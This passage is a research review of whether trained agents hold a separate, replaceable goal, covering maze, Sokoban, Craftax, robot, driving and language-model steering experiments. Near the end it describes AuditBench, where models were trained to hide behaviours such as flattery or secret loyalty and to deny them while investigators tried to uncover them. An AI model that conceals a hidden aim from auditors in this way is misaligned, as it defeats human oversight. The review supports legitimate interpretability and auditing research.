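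An efficient search needs heuristics, or rules of thumb about where to look. Wentworth argues that these usually depend on the environment more than on the goal. For example, if we ignore the walls of a maze, the shortest route is a straight line, so straight-line distance can roughly guide a search for any destination. A process that generates heuristics by ignoring constraints would work for many goals.

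A commenter on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), another of Wentworth's posts, doubts that efficient systems are so flexible. Stockfish, a chess program, combines search with heuristics for judging whether a move is likely to win. If its goal were instead to have as many pawns as possible at some point in the game, those heuristics would be of little use, and someone would have to recompute its table of solved endgames. Among the Sokoban network's heuristics, the filters that extend a path reflect how boxes move and could serve many destinations, but those that start and stop paths at targets serve only the goal it was trained on.

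Wentworth's remaining premise is that training favours compact solutions. If a solution needs only some of a network's weights, the others can take many values without affecting it, so training has more ways to find it. A search process plus a goal could be more compact than a long list of responses. Vendrov objects that common training methods favour small weights, not short descriptions. Vendrov adds that if most weights were free to vary, we should be able to shrink a language model such as GPT-3 by a factor of 10 to 100, but attempts achieved a factor of only about 2 before performance dropped sharply.

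Lucius Bushnaq replied that a solution would be much easier to find even if only half the directions were free. Those directions might also involve combinations of weights, so that no individual weight could be removed. None of the maze, Heist or Sokoban experiments measured whether a solution with a separate goal is more compact than one without, so they leave this premise largely untested.

### Redirecting only the final goal

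If a network contains a general-purpose search, engineers might be able to give that search a different goal. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, Wentworth proposes this as a way to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend. The proposal also assumes that the system has an internal concept of the desired goal, such as "what the user intends". Engineers would find this concept and the search process, then make the concept the search's goal. They would still have to choose the right goal, and Wentworth thinks the method is not robust enough to try on a superintelligent system.

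In the comments, a reader asked why training would produce a general search if the system only ever had one goal, when it could instead build in heuristics that work only for that goal. Wentworth replied that the system would call its search repeatedly on different subproblems. Engineers would change only the "outermost call", which sets the overall goal, and the search could still choose its own subgoals. The reader accepted that a trained system could work this way, but still expected most systems to be closely tuned to their training tasks, with search playing a smaller part.

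The reader also doubted that we could easily redirect an adult's search, even if we could read and edit their brain. Wentworth thought we basically could, because people already take on all kinds of jobs and work out how to do them. But he thought the edited person would be unlike a normal one, because they would pursue the new goal single-mindedly.

Wentworth's reply explains why a search might accept many subgoals, but a fixed reward keeps the overall goal constant, so training could produce a flexible search with that goal built in. To redirect such an agent, an experimenter would have to bypass whatever sets the overall goal and give the search a new one, which would work only if the search could accept it.

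*Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* (2025) describes an attempt to find a redirectable goal representation in the Craftax agent. Craftax seemed promising because many of its tasks have prerequisites and use the same skills, such as navigation and combat. But probing and steering failed, and each weight transplant that worked was tied to a particular goal. The agent might still have represented goals in a form that linear probes could not detect.

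### Direct and amortised optimisation

The case against a separate goal begins with how training produces a policy. In a post for the AI company Conjecture, Beren Millidge distinguishes two kinds of optimisation. A direct optimiser works out the best response to each new situation, like a chess program that searches a tree of possible moves. An amortised optimiser learns a function that maps situations directly to answers. Learning this function takes a lot of computation, but that computation is spread over many uses, each of which takes little.

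A direct chess program needs only the rules and enough computing power, while an amortised one needs to learn from millions of games. Many systems combine the two. AlphaGo, for example, uses a learned policy to pick out promising moves and a search to explore them.

Model-free methods such as PPO produce amortised policies, and nothing in this training requires a separate representation of the goal. A programmer who knows that a setting will never change can replace it with a constant and simplify the code that depends on it. Training might do something similar with a fixed goal, leaving no separate goal representation for an experimenter to change.

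Millidge acknowledges that amortised training could still produce a direct optimiser inside the network, because search may be the best way to solve some problems. Millidge thinks the main obstacle is architecture. Search needs repeated steps, which are hard to fit into a network with a fixed number of layers and no recurrence. The main Sokoban network is recurrent and uses extra steps to improve its plans. A policy trained by an amortised method can therefore do something like direct optimisation while it plays.

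But how much a network searches is a separate question from how easily someone can replace its goal. The Sokoban network searches, but the rules that favour good plans are spread across many weights rather than stored as a separate goal. The maze network has no recurrence, yet an experimenter can often move its target by changing one activation.

### What training on one goal leaves open

A simple formula shows why reward alone cannot settle the matter. Suppose we describe a policy as F(s, g), where s is the situation and g is an internal quantity that represents the goal. If training only ever uses g = g₀, the policy's expected return is

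J(F) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …], with each action a_t drawn from F(s_t, g₀).

Only g₀ appears in training, so two functions earn the same reward there if F₁(s, g₀) = F₂(s, g₀) in every situation s, whatever they do for other goals. In the corridor, "go to square g" and "go to square 8" produce the same moves when g is 8. If an experimenter changes g to 2, an agent with the first rule goes to square 2, while an agent with the second still goes to square 8.

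A network trained on one goal may still have a replaceable goal representation, but if it does, something other than reward must explain why.

The network's architecture is one possible reason that a fixed reward could produce a separate goal. The reward specified how the main maze network should respond to cheese only within its training region, but experimenters could often send the agent elsewhere by editing the network. Convolutional filters probably contribute, because a filter that detects cheese in one place can detect it in another. The edits became less reliable far from the agent's usual route, so the architecture only partly generalized what the agent had learned.

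A preference for simplicity could also favour one function over another, but which one depends on the details. Suppose part of a network must output 8 and computes wg + b, where g is always 1 during training. The output depends entirely on g if w = 8 and b = 0, and not at all if w = 0 and b = 8. A common technique called weight decay penalises large weights. If the penalty is w² + b², it is 64 for both of these solutions but only 32 for w = b = 4. Changing g from 1 to 0 would then halve the output, so g would only partly control it. If the penalty applies only to w, as in some training code, the solution with the smallest penalty is w = 0 and b = 8, which doesn't depend on g.

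The same reasoning applies separately to each aspect of a goal. Moving the cheese during training encourages a network to respond to many positions, but not to many kinds of object. This fits the maze results, where edits could change the target's position, but nobody has shown that they can make the agent seek something other than cheese.

### Several influences instead of one goal

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner's shard theory is an alternative to both a separate goal and a single goal built into the weights. LessWrong's *Shard Theory* describes shards as computations that activate in particular contexts and steer behaviour. When a shard contributes to behaviour that earns reward, training makes that shard more likely to activate in similar situations.

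Shard theory was originally about people. CHAI, the research centre where Turner then worked, summarised it in *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), using the example of someone who feels rewarded when a friend smiles. The reward strengthens the thoughts that came before it, such as deciding to meet the friend or tell a joke, and those thoughts come to influence later decisions. Millidge thinks shard theory mainly describes amortised agents, which repeat and generalise behaviour that was rewarded.

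On this view, one fixed reward can produce several influences on behaviour, because different behaviours lead to reward in different situations. An experimenter might strengthen or weaken each influence without finding a place to insert an arbitrary new goal. The maze results fit this view well. The network was attracted to both the cheese and the corner, and the team weakened one attraction while strengthening the other, without the two edits interfering.

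The Craftax agent offers further support. When the researchers transplanted weights for two goals at once, the agent mostly pursued both, as we might expect if each set strengthened a separate influence. *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* compares these weights to shards and suggests that they respond directly to particular conditions without long-term planning. However, transplants for similar tasks, such as hunting zombies and hunting skeletons, shared many weights, so the influences were not completely separate.

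Shard theory is hard to falsify because it does not specify how many shards a network should have or how large they should be. A single objective can also produce different behaviour in different situations. The single ranking that fitted most of the choices of Brown and Young's agents could come from several shards or from one scoring rule. To test the theory, researchers would need to predict which influences exist and when each should be active, then edit them individually.

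### What the world-model theorems cover

Even if an agent's goal could be replaced, the agent would need to know how to achieve the new one. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that an agent capable of achieving a wide enough range of goals must have learned a world model, which is a representation of what each action leads to.

The theorem concerns agents that receive a goal as an input. The goal can be a sequence of up to n steps, or a choice between several sequences. The agent must achieve every such goal with at least 1 − δ times the highest possible probability. Let P be the true probability that an action in one state leads to another. By watching which actions the agent chooses for different goals, we can calculate an estimate P̂ that satisfies

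|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For a transition with P = 0.5, an agent with n = 101 and δ = 0.1 gives an estimate within about 0.075 of the true value. The estimate improves as the agent becomes more reliable or handles longer goals.

The proof works by offering the agent a choice. Suppose we want to know how often pressing a button opens a door. We ask the agent to press it 100 times and make the door open either at most k times or more than k times. The agent must commit to one of these outcomes with its first action. If the door opens 70% of the time, a good agent will choose "more than k" when k is well below 70 and "at most k" when k is well above 70. The value of k at which its choice changes reveals the probability.

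The theorem does not cover an agent with one objective, because we cannot give it these other goals. Such an agent may still have a world model, but the theorem does not show that it must. Sokoban also violates another assumption, that every state is reachable from every other, because some pushes are irreversible. The theorem also shows only that the agent's behaviour contains enough information to reconstruct a model, not that the agent uses a model to plan.

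*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that choose actions randomly or cannot see the whole environment. It also shows that a smaller set of goals is enough for agents that don't choose randomly. All these agents still receive a goal as an input.

An earlier theorem does cover agents with a single fixed objective. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved that an agent must have learned a causal model if it can adapt to a large enough set of changes in its environment. The proof excludes tasks where the agent's actions affect its score by changing the environment, so it doesn't apply to the maze or Sokoban, even though learning from one reward in many different mazes sounds close to what the theorem describes.

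One reward is sometimes enough to reveal a complete world model. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that estimate the return from each action in each state. Suppose the only reward is for reaching a goal in a maze where actions have predictable results. A square d steps from the goal has value γ^d. Two squares that are both three steps away have the same value, so the estimates do not reveal which of them an action leads to. If the rewards give every square a different value, we can tell where each action leads by matching values. When actions have random results, the mathematical guarantee generally requires at least as many goals as states.

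In practice, the agents sometimes needed fewer goals. In a grid with four rooms, Letcher and colleagues recovered an almost perfect model from one goal when movement was predictable, from four when wind could push the agent, and from 20 when the agent could be teleported. They also extracted a model from an agent that had learned to move a simulated arm to four positions. New policies trained entirely inside that model could make the arm reach particular speeds almost as well as possible, although the original agent had trained only on positions.

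An agent can therefore learn enough to pursue goals it never had. But in this experiment the researchers extracted that knowledge and used it to train new policies. They did not replace a goal inside the original agent. The method also requires estimates for every action, whereas PPO's critic estimates only the value of each situation. None of these theorems implies that an agent represents its goal separately from its knowledge of the world.

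### A comparison that could decide it

To find out whether variation produces a replaceable goal, researchers could train identical networks under one reward and change only the levels. Suppose each maze contains two objects of one shape and one object of another. Reaching the odd one out earns 10 points, and reaching any object ends the episode. The researchers would train several networks on each of three sets of levels:

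| Training levels | Position of the odd one out | Shape of the odd one out |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed target | always the top right corner | always a cross |
| Location varied | anywhere | always a cross |
| Type varied | anywhere | cross, diamond or plus |

Every set would also include pairs of diamonds, pluses and rings so that all the networks saw every shape, but rings would never be the odd one out.

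The researchers would then make the same edits to every network. To change the target's location, they could copy activations from a maze where the odd one out is somewhere else. To change its type from cross to diamond, they could use

v = average activations with an odd diamond − average activations with an odd cross.

Averaging over many mazes would remove most of the information about any particular location. Researchers would then add the same v in new mazes with one cross and two diamonds to see whether the agent goes to a diamond. The fair comparison would be how often the same network reaches its usual target in similar mazes. They could repeat the test with rings to see whether the edit works for a shape that was never a target in training.

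If variation creates a general search with a replaceable target, the edit should work for many shapes in the type-varied networks, perhaps including rings. If training builds in whatever stays constant, experimenters should be able to change the target's location in the location-varied networks but not its type. If shard theory is right, a vector might strengthen the attraction to one shape only in some situations, and different shapes might require edits in different parts of the network.

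Even if the type-varied networks succeeded, that would not show that their objective could be replaced. "Go to the odd one out" would be the correct rule in every level, just as "go to the cheese" was in the original mazes. Any fixed reward leaves some rule unchanged. More variation can force the network to compute more aspects of its goal, but reward alone does not favor making the unchanged rule replaceable.

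Parts of this comparison already exist. Langosco and colleagues trained fifteen maze networks with targets ranging from a fixed location to widely varied ones, although the published single-activation edits cover only one of these networks. *Looking for goal representations in an RL agent* (2024) describes a small network trained on two types of target with alternating rewards. For a short period, picking up a purple key earned nearly 1 point and any other key earned 0.1. Then blue became the valuable colour, and so on.

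In ten training runs, the agent usually scored between 0.9 and 0.95 by the end of each period. At first it had needed more than one period to learn either task, so it must have kept something useful when the reward changed. The researcher suspected it had kept a modular representation of the goal, and planned to edit that representation to make the agent seek a colour it had never trained to seek, such as yellow.

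A simpler possibility is that the agent kept a detector for each colour while training adjusted how strongly each one affected its movements. Nothing in the agent's observations indicated which colour was valuable, so it could switch only because training changed its weights. An edit that reliably sent it to yellow keys would be some evidence against this explanation, especially if the edit replaced the colour in the same part of the network that had previously represented purple or blue.

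## How far the results extend to larger systems

The agents that researchers have redirected in mazes, Heist and Sokoban have a few million weights at most. Many robot models have billions, and Llama 3.3 70B, a language model that researchers have used to test auditing methods, has about 20,000 times as many weights as the maze network. Applying the small-agent results to such systems assumes that large-scale training produces a similar structure, in which one part of the network represents a target and the rest uses it. It also assumes that the methods used to find this structure in small networks work in large ones. Either assumption could be true without the other. A large model might contain a replaceable target that nobody can locate, or it might respond well to edits only because a prompt tells it what to do.

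### What made the small agents easy to study

Five things made the small agents easier to study, and larger systems share only some of them:

| What helped | Robot models | Driving planners | Language-model agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few million weights | no, usually 450 million to 7 billion | yes, in two of the three studied | no, 7 to 70 billion |
| Activations laid out like the board | partly, for image patches | partly, one set per vehicle | rarely |
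| A visible target | usually | no, but its coordinates are an input | sometimes |
| One task | no | roughly | no |
| Researchers knew what to look for | yes | yes | not in an audit |

Size may be the least serious of these differences. Mini and colleagues inspected all 128 channels of a layer by eye, but an automated search can replace that step in a larger network. The maze's spatial layout is harder to replace, because simple arithmetic gave the activation that corresponded to a chosen square, and no such formula gives the location of "what the user wants" in a language model. The team could also compare the same maze with and without cheese because the target was visible. It is much harder to build two situations that differ only in whether the agent is trying to please someone.

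The larger systems are also trained differently. The maze agent learned from one fixed reward and had no goal input. Most robot models of the kind described here learn by imitating demonstrations and receive their goal as a written instruction. Language models learn many tasks and take goals from prompts. Finding a movable goal in one of these systems would therefore not show that a fixed reward can produce one.

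### Changing how a robot moves

A vision-language-action model takes in camera images and an instruction, such as "pick up the apple", and outputs movements for a robot. Developers usually start with a model trained on images and text, then fine-tune it on recorded robot movements. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) steered two of these models, OpenVLA (7 billion weights) and π0-FAST (3 billion).

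They worked on the feedforward layers, whose output is a weighted sum,

FFN(x) = a₁(x)w₁ + a₂(x)w₂ + … + a_m(x)w_m.

Training fixes the vectors w, while the activations a depend on the input. To interpret a vector, the researchers looked at which words it made most likely. They then picked out groups of vectors associated with words such as "slow" and set the corresponding activations to a constant.

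In ten simulated tasks, the "fast" groups moved OpenVLA's arm about 28% farther per run, on average, than the "slow" groups. On a physical arm, the "low" edit made π0-FAST carry a toy penguin lower than in any other condition, but the "high" edit made little difference. A "slow" edit also reduced the speed of the movements that the model predicted, but the robot did not carry out those movements. The researchers had it carry out the unedited movements instead, so that they could compare all the edits in the same situations.

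These edits changed how the model acted but not its goal, and the penguin still went to the basket. The researchers had also deliberately varied height and speed in the demonstrations without mentioning either in the instructions, so the model had already seen the behaviour that the edits brought out.

The method worked less well when other researchers tried to change the target. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) describes a robot told to "approach the chips", with red and yellow chips in view. Strengthening vectors associated with "red" or "yellow" did not consistently move the robot towards that colour, and the results overlapped with those for random vectors. Naming the colour in the instruction worked better. The test was small, with ten runs per condition, but it shows that control over a robot's speed or height does not guarantee control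 over which object it chooses.

*Steering Multirobot Behavior via Closed-Loop Affine Activation Editing* (2026) also targets ways of moving, including velocity, formation and stealth. A separate steering policy chooses the activation edits. The robots' own network does not directly represent avoiding cameras, so the researchers looked for features related to sideways motion, speed and clearance. If the robots avoid a camera, the information about what to avoid probably comes from the steering policy.

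### Changing what a robot picks up

Later work did change the target. In *Editing the Goal*, Perales Valdes and Garg (2026) edited π0.5, a robot model fine-tuned on simulated household tasks. In one pair of scenes, the robot had to choose between two black bowls, one on a stove and one on a wooden cabinet, and put the right one on a plate. The researchers left the instruction unchanged but replaced the model's internal features for "stove" with those for "wooden cabinet", or the reverse. They found these features with a sparse autoencoder.

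With the better of two feature sets, the robot completed the other task in 20 of 20 runs in both directions. Swapping in random features never did this. In four more scenes, where the instructions named different groceries, swapping 16 features per word worked in 16 to 20 of 20 runs. The difference from random features was less clear in these scenes. When the robot had to switch from cream cheese to soup, the chosen features worked 19 times and random ones worked 5 to 14 times.

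The researchers also redirected the robot without the autoencoder. They averaged the difference between the activations for the two words and added twice that average to the activations for the goal word. This worked in 8 to 10 out of 10 runs, while random vectors of the same size never worked.

Replacing the goal word's activations at a single layer worked up to layer 6 of 17 when the word gave a location, but only up to layer 2 when it named an object. Replacing the rest of the instruction as well hardly helped. Also replacing the activations for the camera images made the edit work up to layer 13. Information about the target evidently spreads from the instruction to the representation of the scene, so an edit at a later layer has to change more of the network.

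*Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) separates these stages more directly. The researchers described activations with features made of three numbers each, where a sparse autoencoder uses one. They placed two objects at opposite ends of a table, told the robot to pick up one, and edited the network to make it reach for the other:

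| Activations edited | What the edit should change | Share of the full effect |
|---|---|---|
| The noun, in layer 3 | which object the robot is looking for | 83.8% |
| Image patches, in layer 7 | where it perceives each object | 84.6% |
| The token that gives the action, in layer 23 | the position it reaches for | 99.7% |

The "full effect" is the change produced by replacing all the activations at that site with those from a run aimed at the other object. These figures cover only the first movements the model predicted. Ordinary sparse autoencoder features did about as well for the noun and the final position, and better for the image patches (97.3%).

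The researchers then tested the noun edit over complete tasks, keeping the same edit throughout each trial and randomising the positions of the objects and the basket. In 60 trials with three pairs of objects, the robot always went for the object that the edit specified, and put it in the basket in 93.3% of trials.

Editing the noun goes further than moving the cheese because the experimenter supplies no location. The network finds the new object itself, so one edit works in many layouts. The noun edit changes the type of target, while editing the image patches changes something closer to a belief about where things are. But the noun edit has much the same effect as changing a word in the instruction. The robot still follows the instruction as it interprets it, so its objective stays the same, as it did when Banino and colleagues swapped their agent's goal code.

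Edits that depend on location are harder to maintain as the robot moves. The researchers say reliable control through the image patches would require tracking the objects from one frame to the next. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) likewise argues that the right direction for an edit generally depends on the robot's current state. If so, even an edit that works at every step may need new information each time.

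### Replaying a movement

An edit can also redirect a robot's movements without usefully changing its goal. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) recorded a robot model's activations during one task, then inserted them while the model faced a different scene and instruction. They tested five models that take instructions and a smaller one that does not. In π0.5, the movements followed the recorded task rather than the new one in 99.6% of cases, excluding near ties. The model succeeded at the new task only 2.6% of the time.

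The same experiment was repeated on a physical arm, with the object moved 10 to 15 centimetres from its position in the recorded task. In all 50 trials, the arm went to the old position and closed on empty air or whatever was there. The edit imposed a path through fixed coordinates. If it had given the arm a new target, the arm should have adjusted to the move.

The researchers conclude that fine-tuned robot models store movements tied to particular coordinates, and that this explains why small changes to a scene make them fail. The insertion experiment is weaker evidence for this than it looks. In π0.5, they replaced activations at every step in the last two of the 18 layers that generate the action. This comes close to replaying the recorded movements, much as editing the next-action channels in Sokoban nearly determines the next move. Without these replacements, the physical arm did go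 to the object's new position.

Their tests with altered instructions are more informative about where the robot's goal comes from. With no instruction, one version of OpenVLA completed 96% of tasks in scenes where the right object was easy to guess, but only 12% in scenes that allowed several tasks. When the researchers told π0.5 not to do a task, it did the task anyway in 29 of 30 trials. The model can succeed without using the instruction when the scene almost determines the task, just as the maze agent could reach the cheese by going to the corner when the cheese was always there.

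For scenes where the instruction matters, Grant and colleagues gave the robot no instruction and changed the activations at the positions where one would normally be. This restored the correct choice of task in four of the five models, while random edits and edits from the wrong task did not. This is good evidence that the part of a model that processes language can determine the goal while a later part determines the movements, but the designers had already built separate parts for language and movement into some of these models.

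### Driving planners

Driving policies can have a much more complicated task than the maze agent without being any larger. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied a 1.2-million-weight policy trained with PPO, a 1.4-million-weight policy trained to imitate human drivers, and SMART, a model that predicts the movements of several vehicles. They trained all three on recorded traffic.

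The PPO policy is the closest of these systems to the maze agent. After training on 10,000 scenes, it reached its destination in about 99% of new ones. But it received the destination's coordinates as an input, so it did not have to find the destination from a picture.

Jeon and colleagues trained linear probes to predict where the policy's own car and other vehicles would be one to four seconds later. They then used a method from the Sokoban research, adding the probe's direction for a chosen future position to the activations for another vehicle. They checked whether a probe later in the network predicted a different path for the policy's own car. In most of these tests, they made the other vehicle appear to be heading into the policy's car's path. In the rest, they corrected a mistaken prediction.

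The predicted path changed in 37 of 58 cases for the PPO policy, 36 of 59 for the imitation policy and 40 of 64 for SMART. The edits changed something like a belief about another driver, and the plan often adapted to it. Jeon and colleagues did not edit the destination. They measured the effect with a probe, so the results do not show how often the car would have driven differently.

A separate test suggests that the representations of other vehicles do more than help the car avoid them. When the researchers removed all the other vehicles from the road, the car left the road more often and made less progress, although driving should have become easier. Editing these representations could therefore change behavior unrelated to avoiding collisions.

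### Language models with a goal in the prompt

Language models are less similar to the maze agent, even when they are given a maze to solve. When Arghal and colleagues prompted GPT-OSS-20B to cross their text grids, a linear probe reconstructed only 39.1% of the squares on an 11 × 11 grid, while a probe with one hidden layer reconstructed 75.7%. The model seems to represent the grid in a form that the usual linear tools mostly miss, although the more complex probe may be computing some of the information itself.

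Arghal and colleagues could change this agent's moves only by replacing activations in every layer at once, either at the positions of the grid's text or just before the answer. Neither edit isolates a goal, because the first is close to giving the model a different grid and the second is close to giving it a different answer.

Keys also influenced the agent's behaviour, although the prompt did not ask for this. In grids with a key but no door, the agent picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves went towards the key. When two routes were equally short, it took the one with the key about two thirds of the time. The researchers suggest that the model had learned from text that keys help players progress in games.

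The Heist agent also fetched useless keys after training on a reward for reaching the gem. Similar behaviour can therefore come from very different training. To show that a fixed reward produced a goal in a language model, researchers would have to rule out that the model had learned that goal from text.

### How reliable steering is in language models

Many of the methods used on small agents are hard to apply to agents that work on real websites. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, 2026) studied Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with 7 billion weights. The model had to choose each action from a list of those available on the page, but it invented 32.6% of its 2,071 actions, such as typing into a search box that did not exist.

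A linear probe could partly predict these errors before the model began to answer. Steering along the probe's direction corrected 85% of the invented actions and spoiled 7% of the valid ones. Valid actions were about twice as common, so this made roughly six corrections for every new error. But steering was much less effective when the prompt listed the actions slightly differently. It also corrected mistakes in pursuing the user's task rather than giving the agent a different task.

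Aghzal and colleagues could not trace the errors to a few components either. The best combination of attention heads and feedforward layers they tried corrected only 8.9% of the errors. The information the model relied on also varied. In half of the valid steps, the agent had used the same action before and could recover it from its history when the researchers corrupted the list. Editing one copy of the information would leave the other in place.

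Matched comparisons were easy to make in the maze but mostly failed here. To create a second case that differed in only one respect, the researchers removed the agent's chosen action from the list. The agent invented an action in just 38% of these cases, and after one step the two runs had diverged too far to compare.

The geometry of a representation can cause further problems. Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks* looks at how Llama-3.1 8B represents the days of the week, which lie roughly on a circle in its activations. Ordinary steering adds a vector and so moves in a straight line. On a perfect circle of radius r, the point halfway between two days that are an angle θ apart lies at a distance

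d = r cos(θ/2)

from the centre. Monday and Friday are three sevenths of a circle apart, so the halfway point is only 0.22r from the centre, in a region that represents no day at all.

In Llama, steering in a straight line sometimes made the model favour words that were not days, while steering along the curve moved it smoothly from one day to the next. This problem did not arise in the maze experiments because each location had its own activation. If a large model represents possible goals on a curve, a failed edit may mean only that the edit followed the wrong path.

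### Searching for an unknown objective

In all the experiments so far, the researchers knew what they were looking for, whereas an auditor who suspects that a model has a hidden aim does not know what that aim is. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested how much harder this makes the search in *AuditBench*. They trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and not to admit it. An investigator, itself a language model, then questioned each version and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, succeeding if any guess was right.

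| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Many varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Many varied prompts for the model to write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Many varied openings that the model's answer had to follow | 51.6% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The second prompting technique comes from Marks and colleagues' 2025 audit of a model with a hidden objective. All three of these tools work without access to the model's activations. Tools that do use activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% when the researchers had planted the behaviour by training on invented documents and had used the weaker of two methods to stop the model confessing. They made almost no difference when the researchers had planted the behaviour with example conversations.

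The activation tools may have done badly partly because the investigator used them badly. Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could produce useful evidence without helping the investigator reach the right answer. Their investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, and a more capable one might do better.

Auditing is also easier than redirection, because the investigator only has to name the behaviour. Many of the behaviours, such as flattery, are more like ways of acting than goals. The researchers planted all of them by fine-tuning on text, and the success rate depended heavily on how they did it. The results therefore don't show whether the same tools would find a goal learned from one fixed reward.

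In their November 2026 review of the field, Barez and colleagues warn that the gap between what models can do and what people understand about how they do it may widen as models grow. They think it is unclear whether current methods are suitable and sufficient for detecting serious failures that behavioural tests miss. Their list of open problems includes scaling the methods up and transferring them between transformers (the architecture of most language models) and other kinds of network. The maze and Sokoban networks are not transformers, so applying results from them to language models means changing architecture as well as scale.

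### Are small agents good models of large ones?

Some researchers, including FAR.AI's Sokoban team, hope to learn about larger systems by studying small agents, much as biologists study fruit flies to learn about processes that flies share with larger animals.

The strongest reason for this hope is that researchers can test causes in small agents. Brown and Young, for example, could vary the sequence of goals across many agents, which would be very expensive with large models. Some structure also seems to recur across systems. In the maze network, the cheese's position appears before the direction of the next move. In robot models, edits to the object, its apparent location and the final position work at successive stages. The method that changed plans in Sokoban also changed predicted paths in driving policies.

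Skeptics can reply that the task explains these similarities, because any system that reaches for a named object has to work out which object it is, where it is and how to get there, in roughly that order. The similarities would then be weak evidence about whether the system's overall goal can be replaced. Aghzal and colleagues add that most successes in tracing a network's computations come from narrow tasks with fixed inputs, while an agent's inputs change with every action.

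The robot results show that editing a target can work in a model with billions of weights, so size alone does not prevent it. But the designers gave these models a place for the goal. Whether training on a fixed reward produces a replaceable goal remains untested at this scale.

A direct test would use a large agent trained by reinforcement learning on one reward, with no instruction or other goal input. Researchers would save a copy from before this training. If one edit, fixed in advance, made the trained agent seek a different kind of object in new environments about as competently as it had sought the old one, that would support extending the small-agent results to larger agents. Researchers would also try the edit on the earlier copy, because if it worked there too, the goal representation could have come from earlier training.

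In a test on a language model, the rewarded outcome should never appear in the prompt, and the edit should still work when the wording and format change. The evidence would be even stronger if the people searching for the edit did not know which outcome had earned the reward.

The case against the structure would be stronger if a little retraining made the agent seek the new object, showing that it had the necessary skills, but a wide search found no edit to its activations that did the same. The Craftax agent fits this pattern on a small scale, since researchers could redirect it by transplanting weights but not by steering. Edits that worked only at the prompt's positions, or that required the experimenter to supply the new target's location each time, would also be evidence against a learned goal.

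Failing to find a replaceable goal in a large agent trained on a fixed reward could also mean that the search methods were inadequate. Researchers could check this by building such a goal into another large model and testing whether people who don't know its location can find it. If they can't, their failure to find one in the first agent is only weak evidence that it has none. If they reliably find the planted goal but nothing similar in the first agent, there is much stronger reason to doubt that it has one.
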